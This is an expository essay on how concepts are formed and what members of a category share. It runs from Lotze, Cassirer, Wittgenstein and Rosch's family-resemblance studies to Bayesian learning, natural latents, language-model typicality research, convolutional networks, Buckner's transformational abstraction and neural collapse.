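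Ernst Cassirer, a German philosopher who took up Lotze's idea in 1910, thought that mathematics had always formed concepts this way. In one of his examples, the task is to find two positive whole numbers that add up to 25, the first divisible by 3 and the second by 2. The formulas 6*z* + 3 and 22 − 6*z* give every solution as *z* runs from 0 to 3: 3 and 22, 9 and 16, 15 and 10, 21 and 4. Leaving out what differs between these pairs would discard the numbers. The formulas are just as general, but anyone can recover each pair from them. Cassirer also objected that likeness is only one way to connect the members of a series. They may instead differ in a regular way, as the first numbers in these pairs do by rising in steps of six.

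On this view, cherries and raw meat share some feature values, such as redness, but not a rule relating their features. As a cherry ripens, its colour, firmness and sweetness change together, so a green cherry is probably hard and sour. The redness of a steak has no such connection with sweetness. Someone who knows the rule for cherries can predict one feature of a cherry from another, but would make wrong predictions by applying it to meat.

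Lotze and Cassirer's account of concepts as rules better describes what a concept contains, but it does not solve the selection problem, because they still need a reason to prefer some rules to others. Rules are as plentiful as features. Any collection of cases will fit some function, and "grue" itself expresses a rule relating an object's colour to the date when someone first examines it.

### The size principle

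Probability theory gives one reason to count some shared features and not others. In 2001 the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths described a learner that weighs several hypotheses about which things a concept covers. If the examples are drawn at random from the things the concept covers, a hypothesis that covers fewer things gives each of them a higher probability. Each new example therefore favours the smallest hypothesis that still fits, a result called the size principle.

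Suppose a kitchen contains 100 items of food, including 20 that are red and juicy, 5 of which are cherries. A friend teaches someone an unfamiliar word by repeatedly picking at random an item the word applies to, naming it and putting it back. If the word means "cherry", the chance of picking any particular cherry is 1/5. If it means "red, juicy food", the chance is 1/20. The last column shows the probability that the word means "cherry", assuming these are the only possibilities and were equally likely at the start.

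| cherries shown | chance if "cherry" | chance if "red, juicy food" | probability of "cherry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 1/20 | 80% |
| 2 | 1/25 | 1/400 | 94% |
| 3 | 1/125 | 1/8,000 | 98% |

Both hypotheses fit all three examples. But if the word meant "red, juicy food", it would be a strange coincidence that all three items were cherries. In general, after *k* examples, the probability of a hypothesis *h* that covers them all is proportional to P(*h*)/|*h*|<sup>*k*</sup>, where P(*h*) is its prior probability, before any examples, and |*h*| is the number of things it covers. A hypothesis that fails to cover even one example has probability zero.

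The closure algorithm also chooses the smallest extension that fits, but it does so from the first example, whereas this learner becomes confident gradually. The principle helps to explain how children can learn from positive examples alone. Gold's teacher could choose examples to mislead the learner, but when examples come at random, the absence of plums and tomatoes is itself evidence. This advantage disappears if the learner picks the items and the friend only answers yes or no, because every hypothesis that covers a cherry predicts "yes" with certainty, however many other things it covers.

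Now suppose the friend's first two examples are a cherry and a steak. The steak rules out "cherry", and each example makes "red, juicy food" five times as probable relative to "food", which covers all 100 items. Even if "food" began 100 times as probable, a third red and juicy example would put "red, juicy food" ahead by 125 to 100. So the size principle can favour the group that Lotze rejected. That group is then a reasonable guess about what the friend means, but this does not make it any better for predicting new features.

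The size principle also doesn't determine which hypotheses to consider. If the kitchen contains two steaks, "cherry or steak" covers only seven items, so the learner would prefer it to "red, juicy food" unless it seemed very improbable from the start. "Green" and "grue" might cover the same number of things, and then the learner could choose between them only by their prior probabilities. The learner must already have a list of hypotheses and some idea of how plausible each one is.

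### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, observe that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and infer that babies must do nearly all the work of identifying possible meanings before they hear the word. They propose a mathematical condition that could help explain which candidate meanings different minds arrive at. They call a variable latent if it is part of someone's model of the world but is not observed.

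Suppose that someone observes two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and summarises them with a latent variable Λ. The summary is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so learning more about one part reveals nothing further about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

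Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Thermometers in two well-separated regions give almost the same reading, so measuring either region is enough to find the temperature. Once the temperature is known, knowing the exact motions of the molecules in one region is almost no help in predicting those in the other.

Suppose a bowl holds Lotze's foods, cherries and small steaks on the bone, and the two parts of each item are its surface and the hard piece inside. A person can tell which kind of food an item is from either part, so the kind meets the redundancy condition. It also approximately meets the mediation condition, because once the kind is known, the surface reveals little more about the inside. The fit isn't exact, since a large cherry probably has a large stone. "Red, juicy and edible" fails the mediation condition. It is true of everything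 in the bowl, so someone who knows only that can still learn a great deal about the inside from the surface, since a glossy skin means a stone and not a bone.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that natural latents allow translation between different ways of thinking. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two parts, and each has a summary that meets the mediation condition. If Alice's summary is a natural latent, Bob's is enough to work it out. Bob's summary must contain everything the two parts reveal about each other, because otherwise the parts would not be independent given that summary. Alice's summary can be worked out from either part, so it belongs to this shared information.

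Conversely, only a natural latent guarantees translation whatever summary Bob uses. Bob could use a complete description of the surface, which trivially meets the mediation condition because the inside then has nothing more to teach him about the surface. Translation is then guaranteed only if Alice can work out her summary from the surface alone. The same argument applies to the inside, so her summary must meet the redundancy condition.

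When the conditions hold only approximately, the translation is approximate too. In one calculation, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always shows which side came up more often in the first. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch.

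All this assumes that Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same parts, and whether a natural latent exists can depend on the division. If 1,000 rolls of a die are split into two sets of 500, either set gives a good estimate of the die's bias. If they are split into one roll and the other 999, the single roll reveals almost nothing about the bias, so the redundancy condition fails. Similarly, nobody can work out the temperature of a gas from one molecule. Some distributions have no natural latent, not even an approximate one.

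We therefore still have a selection problem, but it is now about which parts to select. This is progress, because we can divide the world by regions of space and stretches of time without already having the concept in question. A child who sees the outside of a cherry and then bites into it can keep the two observations apart without having a concept of cherries.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions. Someone who expects emeralds first examined after 2100 to be blue does not share most people's predictions, so the theorem does not apply to her, and neither condition shows that she is wrong.

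## Concepts whose members share no single feature

Lotze complained that things share too many features, but many everyday concepts seem to have no informative feature that all their members share. This problem did not arise in early experiments on concept learning, because the psychologists who ran them built a common feature into their materials.

### Hull's Chinese characters

Clark Hull reported the most influential of these experiments in *Quantitative aspects of the evolution of concepts* (1920). According to Kendler and Kendler's encyclopedia article *Concept Formation*, Hull taught college students to answer each of 36 Chinese characters with one of six sounds, such as "oo" or "yer". All the characters paired with a given sound contained the same component, called a radical. The students thought they were simply memorising pairs.

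Once the students knew all 36 characters, Hull showed them new ones with the same radicals. A student who had fully extracted the radicals would name every new character, while one who had only memorised the old characters would have to guess. On the first trial, the students got 27% right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing among six sounds, so they had extracted only a little. They learned best when Hull printed the radicals in red, so that they could see where to look.

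In 1932 the psychologist Kenneth Smoke objected that hardly any real concepts depend on an identical element like a radical. He taught people invented concepts such as "dax", a circle with one dot inside it and another outside. Daxes share an arrangement that isn't contained in any single part of the drawing. Charles Osgood later made a similar point about rats that learn to choose triangles of various sizes and shadings. According to Kendler and Kendler, he doubted that the rats had the concept, because a rat would probably not see three dots, or three towns on a map, as forming a triangle. *Mythological Character of Categorization Research in Psychology* (Epstein, 1982) includes Hull's among the classic experiments that used contrived stimuli.

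Hull himself later tried to explain abstraction without identical elements. The biographical article *Hull, Clark Leonard* describes a person who learns to give the same response to three things that have nothing in common. The bodily sensation of making the response, which is the same each time, serves as the common element. This explains why the person treats the three things alike after training, but it gives no reason to include a fourth unlike thing that has never been paired with the response.

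### Wittgenstein on games

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that the members of some concepts have no feature common to them all. He told readers to look at whether all games share something instead of assuming that they must. Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall does not win or lose. Games also differ in whether they depend on skill, as chess does, or on luck, as roulette does.

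Goldstone and colleagues list some definitions of "game" that fail. "Activity with certain rules" includes debates. "Activity engaged in for fun" includes watching television and may not cover professional baseball. "Competitive activity with winners and losers" includes wars and excludes throwing a Frisbee with a friend. Wittgenstein compared games to a family in which some members have the same build, others the same eyes and others the same walk. The members resemble one another in overlapping ways, and they need not all share any one feature.

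The failure of several definitions does not prove that every definition fails. In 1965 the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum pointed out that the members of a family do share something, their ancestry, which nobody can see by comparing faces. Games might likewise share a purpose that does not show in how people play them. This is a fair reply to Wittgenstein, but it does little to support the common-feature account, because people cannot have formed the concept from a feature they did not notice.

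In 1978 Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but accepts rules that forbid it. The feature that games share is then a relation between a goal, the permitted means and the player's reasons for accepting them. The definition covers chess and baseball and excludes wars and television. Ring-a-ring o' roses is a harder case, since the children have no goal that the rules make difficult. One can reply that it is really a dance, but that changes what counts as a game in order to save the definition. Suits came close enough to show that Wittgenstein was too confident, but people used the word "game" competently for centuries without his definition.

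Someone could also say that all games share the feature of being competitive *or* amusing *or* skilful. Wittgenstein dismissed this as playing with words, like saying that something runs through a whole thread, namely the continuous overlapping of its fibres. Watanabe's way of counting predicates supports him. It supplies such a disjunction for any set, even plums and lawnmowers, so the existence of a disjunction is no evidence that the set is a good one.

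### Measuring family resemblance

In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) quantified Wittgenstein's comparison. They counted how many members of a category have each feature, then added up the counts for each member's features. In the table's example of five members and five features, four members have feature 1 and four have feature 2, three have feature 3 and three have feature 4, and only E has feature 5.

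| member | features | family resemblance score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 |
| C | 1, 3, 4 | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 |
| D | 1, 2, 4 | 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 |
| E | 1, 2, 5 | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 |

No feature belongs to all five members, so a program that kept only the features common to every list would keep none. The members still resemble one another, though, and the score shows which ones resemble the others most.

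Rosch and Mervis gave 400 students names of things, such as "chair" and "bus", and had them spend a minute and a half listing attributes for each. The names covered 20 items in each of six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. In four categories only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. "You eat it" applied to every fruit, but also to many things that are not fruit.

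Students in an earlier study had rated how well each item fitted their idea of its category. The items with the highest family resemblance scores were also those the students had rated most typical. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Rosch and Mervis also found a plausible reason why people insist that such categories have common features. The five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical (horse, blimp, skates, wheelbarrow and elevator) shared two. Someone who hears "vehicle" and thinks of cars and buses will find many common features. Locke's procedure would produce a concept from those examples, but it would exclude skates.

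The claim that nothing is common to all members is less well supported than the correlations. The furniture list included a vase and a telephone, and the weapon list included "words". Someone who denies that a telephone is furniture could argue that Rosch and Mervis failed to find a common feature because some of their items did not belong. The students also listed only what occurred to them, and few people would think to write that a chair is a solid object.

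Correlations cannot show that overlapping features make a member typical, so Rosch and Mervis also invented categories, each made up of six strings of letters with no letter common to all six. In one design, students made an average of 2.4 errors while learning the strings that overlapped most with the rest of their category, and 9.5 on those that overlapped least. They also recognised the high-overlap strings faster and rated them more typical. When all the strings in a category overlapped equally, these differences disappeared. Resemblance to a rival category had the opposite effect, raising errors from 7.1 for strings that shared few letters with it to 12.6 for strings that shared many.

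The common-feature account fits narrower categories better. When Rosch and Mervis repeated the attribute-listing task with pictures of chairs, cars and lamps, they found many more attributes shared by all members of a category than they had found for furniture or vehicles. Typicality still varied among members and still correlated with family resemblance.

### What typicality does not show

Goldstone and colleagues describe how widely typicality affects thought. People are quicker to confirm that a typical member belongs to its category, and they mention it sooner when listing members. They are also more willing to assume that the rest of the category shares a typical member's properties. A strict definition does not explain these differences, because all members satisfy it equally.

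A concept can have typical members and still have a definition. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman studied concepts that plainly have definitions, including *odd number*. People rated 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, and they were quicker to confirm good examples than poor ones, even though they knew that a number is either odd or not.

Graded judgements therefore neither refute nor establish a definition, and the result for odd numbers does not show that *fruit* has necessary and sufficient conditions. Rosch and Mervis can accept the result, because they expected family resemblance to matter whether or not a category has formal criteria. The finding suggests that people can use one set of features to recognise members quickly and another to decide whether something belongs, much as they did with the skunk that looked like a raccoon.

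Unstable category boundaries are better evidence against definitions. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg found in 1978 that people often contradicted their own earlier answers about whether borderline things belonged to a category, whereas nobody who understands odd numbers changes their mind about whether 447 is one. But some of this inconsistency may come from ignorance of the facts, since a person could have a definite idea of disease and still be unsure whether a stroke fits it.

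### Prototypes and exemplars

A prototype model can represent a category like the one in the table because it requires a feature of the concept to be common among the members, but the feature need not be universal. The prototype of the five members could be {1, 2, 3, 4}, since at least three of the five have each of those features, though no member has all four. For quantities, the prototype may be the most frequent value or the average. Goldstone and colleagues give the example of four lizards with tails of 3, 3, 3 and 7 inches, for which the most frequent length is 3 and the average is 4. In this model, a person classifies something new by comparing it with the prototypes of the available categories and choosing the most similar.

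In an exemplar model, a person remembers individual members of a category, rather than a summary, and compares a new thing with all of them. This departs further from the common-feature account, because the person generalises without discarding the differences between members. They have to store details that seem irrelevant, but can use them later if they turn out to matter.

Prototype and exemplar models are hard to tell apart because they can predict the same results. In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele trained people on distorted versions of several dot patterns without showing them the originals. The participants later classified the originals better than they classified new distortions. They may have formed prototypes, but an exemplar model can also produce this result. Suppose the similarity between two things starts at 1 and halves with every feature on which they differ. The unseen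 prototype {1, 2, 3, 4} differs from A, B, C and D by one feature each and from E by three, so its total similarity to the members is 4 × 1/2 + 1/8, or about 2.13. Member A is identical to itself and differs from each of the others by two features, for a total of 1 + 4 × 1/4 = 2. The prototype has the higher total even though the model stores only the members.

Medin and Schaffer designed their nine objects to distinguish prototype models from exemplar models. The prototype of category A is 1111, which is closer to 1110 than to 1010. Any prototype model that gives weight to the typical values therefore predicts that 1110 is at least as easy to classify as 1010. But 1110 differs by one feature from two members of category B, 1100 and 0110, while 1010 differs by one feature from two members of its own category, 1110 and 1011, and from no member of B. An exemplar model can therefore predict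 that 1010 is easier, and Medin and Schaffer's subjects did make fewer errors on it.

This result favours exemplars for small sets of artificial objects that people see repeatedly, but most people do not learn about birds that way. Goldstone and colleagues report supporting evidence from ordinary expertise, where doctors diagnosed skin disorders more easily when a case resembled one they had seen before, even if they knew the shared features were irrelevant.

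People have trouble learning some family resemblance categories in the laboratory, even though many natural concepts have a similar structure. *A dimensional summation account of polymorphous category learning* (Wills, Ellett and colleagues, 2020) studies such categories, in which a thing needs enough of the typical features but no particular one. Training people on the separate features beforehand made the categories easier to learn, which suggests that part of the difficulty is in identifying the features before adding them up.

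### Compression and detail

Dropping differences saves memory but loses detail. People seem to remember the category and some of the detail. In experiments that Goldstone and colleagues describe, when people reproduced something they had seen, the result was a compromise between the thing itself and its category. After a delay, they relied more on the category.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, asked whether language models make the same compromise. They assembled 1,049 items in 34 categories, with people's typicality ratings, from studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. They extracted vectors for the items from more than 40 models. Some vectors came from a model's input layer, which represents a word the same way in every context. Others came from later layers as the model processed a sentence such as "This is a robin."

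To compare categories, Shani and colleagues sorted the vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. They used k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres and moves them to reduce the squared distances from the vectors to their nearest centres. Agreement between the groups and the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters (adjustable numbers), scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

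These are respectable scores for vectors that nobody trained to reproduce the categories. But Shani and colleagues used the human categories to pick the best layer, which inflates the scores somewhat. The reported results for input layers are also inconsistent. The text gives an average of about 0.45, but the appendix gives values from 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and below 0.05 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

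Agreement on typicality was much weaker. If the vectors captured typicality, the vector for "robin" should be closer to that for "bird" than "penguin" is. For the input layers, correlations with human ratings were 0.25 to 0.38 for BERT-large and mostly below 0.2 for models that generate text. Word2Vec, a much simpler system from 2013, reached 0.35 to 0.44. The layers that best separated the categories generally did even worse on typicality. The paper describes the measure in two ways, as similarity to the category's name and as similarity to the centre of its members. The second is closer to what Rosch and Mervis meant by family resemblance.

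Their simple count of features had correlated with typicality at above 0.8. They had chosen items to cover the whole range from typical to atypical, which makes high correlations more likely, but the gap is still large. The models' vectors apparently contain enough information to separate fruit from furniture without ranking fruits as people do.

Shani and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from a score that combines compression with loss of detail:

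*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + *βD*

*I*(*X*; *C*) is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. Fewer bits mean more compression. If there are *N* items and group *c* contains *n<sub>c</sub>* of them, *I*(*X*; *C*) equals log<sub>2</sub> *N* − (1/*N*) Σ *n<sub>c</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *n<sub>c</sub>*. The distortion, *D*, is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. The weight *β* was 1 in the main comparison. A low total means the groups are few and compact. The groups from k-means always scored lower than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues infer that models are biased towards statistical efficiency while people preserve richer meaning.

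A small example shows why that inference is doubtful. Suppose a model represents six animals by single numbers: robin 1, sparrow 2, bat 3, penguin 7, seal 8 and dolphin 9. Any split into two groups of three carries one bit of information. Splitting the animals into fliers and swimmers gives a distortion of 0.67, for a total of 1.67. Splitting them into birds and mammals gives a distortion of 6.89, for a total of 7.89.

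K-means would find the flyers and swimmers because it searches for groups with low distortion. People formed *bird* and *mammal* without using the model's numbers, so their categories will almost always have higher distortion. This is evidence that human categories are not the most compact groups in the model's space, but it does not show how much detail people keep or whether the model discards it. The weak typicality correlations are better evidence of a difference, since measuring them at the input layer did not involve k-means.

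Other recent work finds a closer match. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models for the word that fits a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Given 24 worked examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 produced the exact word 89% of the time.

Xu and colleagues then compared the vectors that the model had formed from the descriptions. The similarities between these vectors correlated at 0.78 with human ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older system with one fixed vector per word. The vectors also correctly predicted, 52% of the time, which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out, compared with 43% for FastText and 33% for guessing.

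Shani and colleagues tested Llama 3 at the same size and found almost no correlation with typicality at the layer that worked best for categories. The two teams obtained their vectors differently, which probably explains part of the contrast. After "This is a robin", a text-generating model has to predict what comes next, which may not require much information about robins. After a description, it has to predict the word being described, so the vector should contain what distinguishes that concept from others. The descriptions also supply information, such as the category in "a small bird".

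The tests differ as well. Picking the odd one out of a robin, a sparrow and a hammer requires only a rough grasp of categories, which Shani and colleagues also found in the models they studied. Ranking robins above penguins requires distinctions within a category. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Neither covers the strongest closed models, whose vectors outsiders cannot inspect. A more direct comparison would check vectors formed from descriptions and from single words in the same model against the same typicality ratings.

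## Neural networks that cancel irrelevant variation

Rosch and Mervis could count the features that chairs share because students had already described each chair in words. A photograph contains only pixels, and two photographs of the same chair, taken from the front and from behind, may have almost no pixel values in common. Those they do share probably come from the wall. A program that kept only the pixel values common to every photograph would therefore keep nothing about chairs. The photographs do have features in common, but a system has to construct them from the pixels.

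In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that no AI program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images. He wrote that researchers did the abstraction themselves and left the programs little to do but search. According to Buckner, by 2018 convolutional networks could label chairs in a standard collection of photographs with 50 to 70% accuracy, although chairs were the hardest of its 20 categories. Later networks label chairs much more accurately.

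Differences in viewpoint, position, size and lighting change the pixels in an image of a chair without affecting whether it is a chair. Computer vision researchers call such differences nuisance variation. The same few kinds affect nearly every category of visible object, so a method that cancels them for chairs will also help with tables.

### Invariance and equivariance

Let *x* be an input, *g* a change to it, such as a shift to the right, and *f* the function that turns inputs into representations. The function is invariant under the change if the representation stays the same:

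*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*.

It is equivariant if the representation changes in step with the input:

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*′(*f*(*x*)) for every *x*,

where *g*′ is the matching change to the representation. Suppose someone shifts a picture two pixels to the right and nothing falls off the edge. The number of lines in it stays the same, so the number is invariant. A map of where the lines are shifts by two pixels as well, so the map is equivariant. An equivariant representation keeps track of position, while an invariant one discards it. Otsuka treats invariance as the basis of a separate tradition in the theory of concepts, which he traces to a 1944 paper by Cassirer.

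A simple way to get exact invariance under quarter-turns is to apply any function that scores pictures to a picture in all four orientations and keep the highest score. Giving the picture a quarter-turn beforehand produces the same four pictures in a different order, so the highest score does not change.

The recipe doesn't work for the change in view when someone walks around a chair. Two chairs can look identical from the front but different from the back, so no function *g* can turn every front view into the correct back view. A network has to learn from examples which front and back views go together.

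### Convolution, thresholding and pooling

Convolutional networks handle changes of position by repeating three operations. A strip of five pixels, where 0 is dark and 1 is light, is enough to show them.

1. **Convolution** applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. The filter (−1, 1) subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. It turns the strip 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 into [0,1,0,0], where the 1 marks the edge between dark and light. It turns 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 into [0,0,0,1]. The edge has moved two places to the right and so has the response, which makes this step equivariant.
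2. **Thresholding** replaces negative responses with zero. The strip 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 has an edge of the opposite kind and gives [0,−1,0,0], which becomes [0,0,0,0]. Without this step, a light-to-dark edge could cancel a dark-to-light edge when a later layer adds up the responses.
3. **Pooling** passes on the largest response in a group. The largest value in both [0,1,0,0] and [0,0,0,1] is 1, so the output records that there is an edge but not where it is.

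Pooling also discards the number of edges, since [0,1,0,1] gives 1 too. A network that pooled over the whole picture straight away could not distinguish a triangle from the same lines and corners scattered across the page. Networks therefore pool over small groups and repeat the three operations in further layers. With groups of two, [0,1,0,0] becomes [1,0] and [0,0,0,1] becomes [0,1]. This output still records roughly where each edge is, so the next layer can detect edges that meet in a corner. By the last layers, each unit responds to a large part of the picture.

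Pooling over small groups gives only approximate invariance to shifts. Moving the response from the first place to the second leaves the pooled result at [1,0], but moving it to the third changes the result to [0,1].

Applying one filter everywhere also means the network has much less to learn. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a unit connected to every value needs 150,528 weights, while a filter covering three by three pixels needs 27. Once trained, the filter detects the same pattern anywhere in the picture.

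Pooling can also combine the outputs of different filters, which lets a network learn to tolerate changes that its designers did not plan for. Suppose one filter responds to chairs seen from the front and another to chairs seen from behind. A unit that passes on the larger of their responses will respond strongly to either view.

Such a unit responds to "front view or back view", which looks like the sort of disjunction Wittgenstein dismissed as playing with words. A unit could just as well combine a chair detector with a lawnmower detector. But disjunctions made up for one category don't help with others, whereas Buckner expects the transformations that help a network recognise chairs to help with tables and beds too. That gives some reason to think the network has learned how objects change with viewpoint, and has done more than list the views in its training examples.

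### Locke's triangle as a region

Buckner argues that convolutional networks carry out a form of Locke's abstraction, which he calls transformational abstraction. Layer by layer, they turn representations of particular things into formats that better tolerate nuisance variation, meaning the variation a system must overcome to succeed at a given set of classification tasks. He calls one format more abstract than another, for those tasks, if it tolerates this variation better. Locke never explained how the mind leaves out the details that differ between particular things, and Buckner proposes pooling as the mechanism.

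This also lets Buckner explain Locke's general triangle, which was supposed to be all and none of the particular kinds at once. He takes the general idea to be a region in the space of possible representations. Equilateral, isosceles and scalene triangles all have points in the region, but the region itself has no particular angles, which is why Berkeley could not picture a general triangle.

Treating the general idea of a triangle as a region answers the charge of inconsistency, because a region can contain both equilateral and scalene triangles without being either, just as the range from 1 to 10 contains both odd and even numbers without being odd or even. This is less convincing as an interpretation of Locke, because he thought the general idea contained parts of particular ideas, whereas the region contains a point for each whole triangle. Buckner says he is more interested in the problem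 than in historical accuracy. His solution also requires the region to have the right boundary, and training on triangles does not guarantee that a figure with one slightly curved side will fall outside it.

### Running the network in reverse

Hume could not explain how a suitable example comes to mind when someone reasons about a whole class. Buckner proposes that the mind runs the same transformations backwards. It starts from a point in the region for triangles and restores a particular size, position and set of angles.

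Pooling loses information, since a largest response of 1 could come from an edge in the second place or the fourth. Buckner argues, however, that the network as a whole loses less than a single pooling unit does. He cites a 2016 study by Hong and colleagues, who found that information about nuisance variables such as position was easier to recover from the deepest layers than from earlier layers or the raw input.

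If so, the network keeps information about position. The output units that classify the object don't depend on it, but other units could still use it. This is closer to selective attention than to leaving position out, and it fits the reading of Locke on which he and Berkeley had little to disagree about.

Buckner also points out that a separate network can fill in plausible details where information is missing. His example is a 2015 network that draws chairs from many angles and can draw designs halfway between two known ones. But its designers trained it to produce pictures from numbers that specify the chair's design and the viewpoint. It therefore shows only that a network can go from a description to an example, not that a network for recognising chairs can run in reverse.

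Buckner's later paper *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination* looks to generative adversarial networks as models of imagination. Each pairs a network that produces pictures with another that distinguishes them from real ones, and training improves both. His 2024 book, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, uses them to answer a question that the philosopher Jerry Fodor put to Hume about how the thought of a bell produces the thought of food in someone who has often met the two together.

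*Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a commentary on the book posted in 2025, objects that these networks bear on a different question. They can go from the general idea of a bell to a picture of some bell, but not from bells to food. This is true of generative adversarial networks, but other networks do learn associations. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) points out that training a network to predict what comes next, as developers do with language models, suits this kind of learning. Past pairings then affect what the network does now because training has changed its weights.

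Neither kind of network fully solves the problem of Hume's geometer, who needs a triangle that tests her claim. A program that drew triangles at random would soon draw an obtuse one and expose the flaw in the proof about the perpendicular. But if she claimed that no triangle has two equal sides, the program would almost never draw an isosceles triangle to refute her, because two sides would have to match exactly. To find one, it would have to use the claim to guide its search.

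### How much is built in

Buckner takes the success of these networks as support for empiricism, by which he means the view that general-purpose mechanisms learn most concepts from experience. But engineers built convolution into the networks rather than leaving them to learn it from experience. Rothschild notes that convolution makes a network process all small areas of a picture in the same way, and claims that networks can feasibly learn visual recognition only with structure of this kind. His claim is too strong if he means convolution specifically, because transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can recognise objects without it when they have enough training images. But transformers also have built-in structure.

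Some critics conclude that the networks support rationalism. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) replies that built-in structure does not refute empiricism, since Hume himself needed innate principles to explain how people combine simple ideas into complex thoughts. Buckner's book accepts innate faculties and denies only innate ideas.

The disagreement is then about how specific the built-in structure is. Convolution builds in the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it occurs, which is not specific to chairs. Rothschild argues, however, that even if a single learning mechanism works for vision, language and games, human learners may still have innate biases specific to number, agency or space. That seems right, because a network's success shows only that a concept can be learned in a certain way, and people may learn it differently.

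Rushing and Herrmann (2025), in *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, object that Buckner never formulates his theory of the mind's general-purpose faculties precisely enough for researchers to derive and test predictions. They also find almost nothing in the book about statistical learning theory. This omission matters for abstraction because the theory behind Find-S gives a number of examples that is enough for a stated accuracy, whereas knowing that a network tolerates nuisance variation is not enough to work out how many chairs it must be trained on before it recognises new ones.

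Lopes argues that such networks can never arrive at concepts, but Buckner's other critics mostly accept that they recognise objects well. The networks do not always recognise objects as people do, however. They tolerate large changes of viewpoint, but adding a small amount of carefully chosen noise to a picture can make a network confidently name the wrong object, even though people see hardly any difference. Such pictures often fool other networks with different designs and training data.

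Buckner replies that he wants to explain only how mammals in general recognise natural objects, and that networks need not make the same errors as mammals on artificial pictures to do this. He also reports that networks and people confused broadly the same objects, but that the networks' performance on individual pictures was a poorer guide to people's performance than that of rhesus monkeys. This suggests that the networks resemble human vision in general but not in detail.

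### Neural collapse

Pooling discards some differences because of how the network is built, but training can remove many more. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied what happens when training continues after a network classifies practically all its training pictures correctly.

Training can continue because it reduces a quantity called the loss, which also depends on confidence. With the usual loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct class, a picture correctly classified at 60% contributes 0.51 and one at 99% contributes 0.01. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three designs on seven collections of pictures, and recorded the vector that each picture produced just before the final classification. As the loss fell towards zero, they found four changes:

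- The vectors for pictures in the same class converged on their average, the class mean.
- The class means became equally long and equally far apart in angle, measured from the average of all the vectors.
- The weights that the final layer uses for each class lined up with that class's mean.
- The network came to choose whichever class had the nearest mean.

The angle follows from a short calculation. Scale the *C* class means to length 1. Because each is measured from the overall average and all the classes are the same size, they add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is therefore zero as well. It consists of *C* terms equal to 1, one for each mean with itself, and *C*(*C* − 1) terms equal to the cosine of the angle between two different means. So

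*C* + *C*(*C* − 1) cos *θ* = 0, which gives cos *θ* = −1/(*C* − 1).

With two classes, the means point in opposite directions. With three, they are 120° apart, and with ten, about 96° apart. These are the largest angles possible for equally long, equally spaced means.

Complete collapse would fully carry out the common-feature account, at least for the training pictures, by giving every chair the same vector and discarding whatever distinguished one chair from another. The final decision also resembles a prototype model, since the network compares each picture with an average member. But every training chair would be equally close to the average, so none would be more typical than another. Equal angles between the means would also remove the tree of general concepts. In the collection whose ten classes include cats, dogs and trucks, a cat would be no closer to a dog than to a truck.

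To tell whether a network has found what chairs have in common, we need to see where it places new pictures. Collapse on the training pictures is not enough, because large networks can memorise randomly assigned labels and then bring together pictures that share nothing except the label.

The evidence on whether neural collapse helps a network handle new pictures is mixed. Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new pictures and resistance to deliberately misleading ones tended to improve as collapse progressed. But longer training could have produced both the collapse and the improvements without either causing the other. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the network's representations of new pictures did not collapse as those of the training pictures did. In several experiments, more collapse on the training pictures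 went with worse results on new pictures and when researchers reused the network for another task.

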